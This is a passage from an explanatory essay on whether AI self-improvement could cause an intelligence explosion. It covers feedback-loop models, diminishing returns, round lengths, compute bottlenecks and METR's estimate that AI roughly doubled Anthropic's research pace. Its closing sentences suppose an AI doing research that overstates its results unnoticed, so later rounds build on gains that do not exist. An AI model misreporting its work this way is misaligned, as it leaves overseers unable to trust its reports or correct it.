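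Hardware can also improve through feedback, because AI could design better chips, or AI and robots could build more of them. These loops are slower than the software loop because chip factories have to change their equipment or expand, but Davidson and colleagues think the hardware loops are more likely to accelerate. They estimate that each doubling of hardware research has historically produced roughly five doublings of computing per dollar. They add that twice as many robots could build twice as many new robots, if materials didn't run short. Leaving aside regulation and conflict, they give chip design about a 65% chance of accelerating by itself and chip production about 80%. Even if better software alone isn't enough for an explosion, better hardware could still lead to a slower one.

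### Ideas that get harder to find

In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed that research can become much harder over time. The number of transistors that fit on a chip had doubled about every two years for decades, but by 2014, keeping up that pace took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found that research had also become less productive in farming and medicine.

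Bloom's figures for chips suggest that self-improvement doesn't have to fizzle out. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort grew 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, so *r* was about 5. Chips got better much faster than ideas got harder to find, so if the chips had been doing the research themselves, progress would have accelerated.

A formula from the economist Charles Jones makes the condition exact. If *A* is software efficiency and *L* is the amount of research labour, then

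d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

Here *δ* sets the overall pace. *λ* is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and *β* is above 0 if ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate falls whenever *β* is above 0. But when AI does the research on a fixed number of chips, *L* rises in proportion to *A*. As Ord explains, the right-hand side is then proportional to *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*), so the growth rate rises if *λ* is greater than *β*. In this model *r* equals *λ*/*β*, so the condition is again that *r* is above 1.

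Copies of one AI share its blind spots, so they may repeat one another's experiments more often than a varied group of people would. That would lower *λ*, though good coordination could reduce the duplication.

David Thorstad, the philosopher who criticised the power-seeking theorem, argued in 2024 that people who predict an intelligence explosion have not adequately supported their central assumption that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that diminishing returns, bottlenecks and physical limits all count against it. He also says that exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains at tasks such as chess.

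The chess evidence is weaker than it looks, because whether progress appears linear or exponential depends on the scale. Ord points out that chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is favored by about ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every ten years, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of ten each decade. Neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence.

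Thorstad is right that a few years of fast progress would be poor evidence that acceleration will continue over many orders of magnitude. His objection is weaker against a prediction of only ten doublings in efficiency, because *r* would have to stay above 1 for only a year or two. That thousandfold gain might not make an AI vastly more intelligent than people, but it would let the same chips do a thousand times as much work.

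Even a short burst could stall, however. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts" that end because AI is much better at improving some parts of the software than others. Suppose training has two necessary parts that each account for half of the cost, and AI can improve only one. Making that part a hundred times cheaper cuts the total cost by 49.5%, so overall efficiency doesn't quite double. Some parts also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses half of a chip's potential speed can become at most twice as fast.

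### How long one round of improvement takes

AI improves in rounds, whereas the feedback model treats progress as smooth. In each round, researchers test ideas and train a new model, which can help with the next round only when it is ready. Ord calls the time for one round the generation time. He proves that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

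If every round of self-improvement takes at least a day, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total gain is finite, even if it is enormous. For growth to reach infinity by a fixed date, the rounds must shorten fast enough. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year and so on, their total time grows without limit, so only finitely many fit before any date. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year and so on, infinitely many fit into two years.

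In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described an explosion of this kind, in which AIs do the research that makes computers faster. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the AIs would then think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Computing speed would become infinite after four years. This would eventually require chip factories to introduce new technology in less than a second.

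Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero, and the physical steps involved are a good reason to think so. An AI can already complete some rounds of self-improvement in seconds by rewriting its own instructions or the program that manages its tools. But such changes affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so Ord expects their gains to run out quickly.

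If each round of improvement takes some minimum time, growth can't become infinite in a finite time, but it can still be very fast. Suppose each doubling in the earlier example takes one round, and no round can take less than a month. The first six doublings take about 17.6 months and the last four take a month each, so a thousandfold gain takes about 22 months instead of 19. If the minimum is three months, roughly the time it now takes to train a leading model, the same gain takes about 34 months. Growth becomes exponential once rounds reach their minimum length, but doubling every month is still a gain of about 4,000-fold in a year.

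Ord thinks an explosion could plausibly have several phases. First, AI would take over more of the research and shorten the rounds, so growth would speed up. As the rounds approached their minimum length, growth would become a steady exponential, much faster than people could achieve. Finally, it would level off as AI approached some ceiling. Ord adds that AI research could be dangerously fast without accelerating. If AI did the research ten times as fast as people would, it would make a decade of progress every year.

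### When thinking has to wait for compute

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use chips. Suppose researchers spend half their time thinking and half waiting for experiments that nobody can shorten. An AI that thought infinitely fast would still need five weeks to finish a ten-week project, so it would only double the pace, however intelligent it was.

Waiting may not be this rigid, since a better researcher can plan more informative experiments or stop a failing one early. Economists use a formula that covers a range of cases. If *K* is research compute and *L* is research labour, effective research effort is

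*F* = (*γK*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*)*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

where *γ* sets the relative importance of compute and *ρ* measures how easily labour can replace it. Economists often express the same thing as the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, where *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*. If *σ* is above 1, enough labour can make up for a fixed supply of compute. If *σ* is below 1, effort can never exceed *γ*^(1/*ρ*) × *K*, no matter how many researchers there are.

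The table assumes that *γ* is one half and shows how much faster research goes when labour increases but compute doesn't.

| *ρ* | *σ* | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5 times | 6 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 1 | 32 times | no maximum |

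In the first row, researchers spend half their time waiting. Researchers at Epoch AI suggested that AI research might resemble American manufacturing, where economists have estimated *σ* at about 0.7. If it does, even unlimited superhuman labour would make research only about six times as fast.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure *σ* for AI research itself. They used 27 yearly records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The companies responded by using much more compute per researcher, as expected if compute can easily replace labour. The strength of that response gave a *σ* of 2.58. On this estimate, compute would not be a hard bottleneck.

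But a result from a small model may not hold for a large one, so researchers may need experiments close in size to the leading models. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive, even though the price per operation fell. Companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that they could not easily do without large experiments. When Whitfill and Wu adjusted for the size of the leading models, they estimated *σ* at −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

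If the estimate of 2.58 for *σ* is right, software alone could produce an explosion, provided the returns to research were high enough. If the near-zero estimate is right, software alone could do so only if each discovery made later ones so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers would also produce an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

Neither estimate deserves much weight, because the data are poor. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%, which is hard to reconcile with a ratio of one third.

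Davidson had replied to both the comparison with manufacturing and the argument about large experiments a few months earlier, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He notes that studies of manufacturing typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an explosion might increase AI labour by many orders of magnitude. He adds that they measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how fast progress would be if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one, and their median answer was six times as fast.

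He also argues that when software becomes twice as efficient, a fixed number of chips can run twice as many experiments on models of the same capability. The biggest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of compute, so the world can now run fewer experiments as large as the biggest runs of the day than it could ten years ago, but algorithms have kept improving. This is a strong reply to the second estimate, though the number of researchers also grew enormously over those years and may have made up for the shortage.

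Davidson concludes that *ρ* is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which would leave the early stages of an explosion largely unaffected. He bases this partly on his judgement, informed by talking to AI researchers, that a maximum speed-up of less than tenfold is implausible. By the formula, however, the bottleneck could matter fairly early. With a thousand times the labour, a *ρ* of −0.2 instead of 0 cuts the speed-up from 32 times to 10. Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 in less than a year.

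### How much AI already speeds up AI research

AI companies now use their own models for so much research that outsiders can try to measure the effect. The most detailed attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They conducted about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

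METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's general capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

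This is good evidence that better AI speeds up research, as the feedback model assumes, but it does not show that *r* is above 1, because adding AI labour can raise the pace once even if each later doubling takes longer than the last. The 80% is also uncertain, since Tadepalli attributes much of Anthropic's speed-up to growth in research compute, which includes experiments as well as final training runs. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could accelerate other developers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

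Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop can keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. By their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If *r* is 1, that gain has to double research productivity for the loop to sustain itself, an increase of about 15% per point.

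The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, while 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high, but they think the gain per point is increasing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Ord warns that rough measurements close to such a threshold can't reliably show which side of it a system is on, and that crossing it for a while doesn't guarantee an explosion.

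Cunningham and colleagues also collect evidence on AI's role in AI research. How much of the work it can do without people depends on the kind of task. According to developers' reports on recent models, AI generally beats people who have between 8 and 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but it seldom solves complex debugging problems. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to coding by its own AI had grown 100-fold in six months. To grow that much, the share must have started at 1% or less, but the rapid growth still suggests that the company finds the work valuable. AI's uneven results across tasks suggest that people could remain a bottleneck in some parts of research long after AI has taken over others.

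Whether better thinking can replace compute depends partly on how well AI chooses what to try next. In an Anthropic study, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview beat the human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. A lab that makes better decisions gets more from the same chips, which somewhat supports Davidson's view that compute isn't a rigid bottleneck. But a win rate doesn't show how much less compute a lab needs when it makes better decisions. The advantage also might not carry over to experiments on the largest models, where Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests that the bottleneck is tightest.

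AI also has to find new ideas to keep improving once the easy gains are gone. The evidence Cunningham and colleagues cite is mixed. In a 2025 study by Si and others, AI-generated research ideas received high ratings compared with human ones. But an idea can look good and still fail when tested, and in 2026 Trehan and Chopra found weaknesses in the judgement and execution of AI's autonomous research. Cunningham and colleagues think AI might make steady gains on benchmarks while remaining worse at major breakthroughs, such as a way for models to learn efficiently in new surroundings. They add that an AI could come across such a method while pursuing a better benchmark score. Mistakes are another risk. If AI did all the research and sometimes overstated its results without anyone noticing, later rounds could build on improvements that didn't exist.
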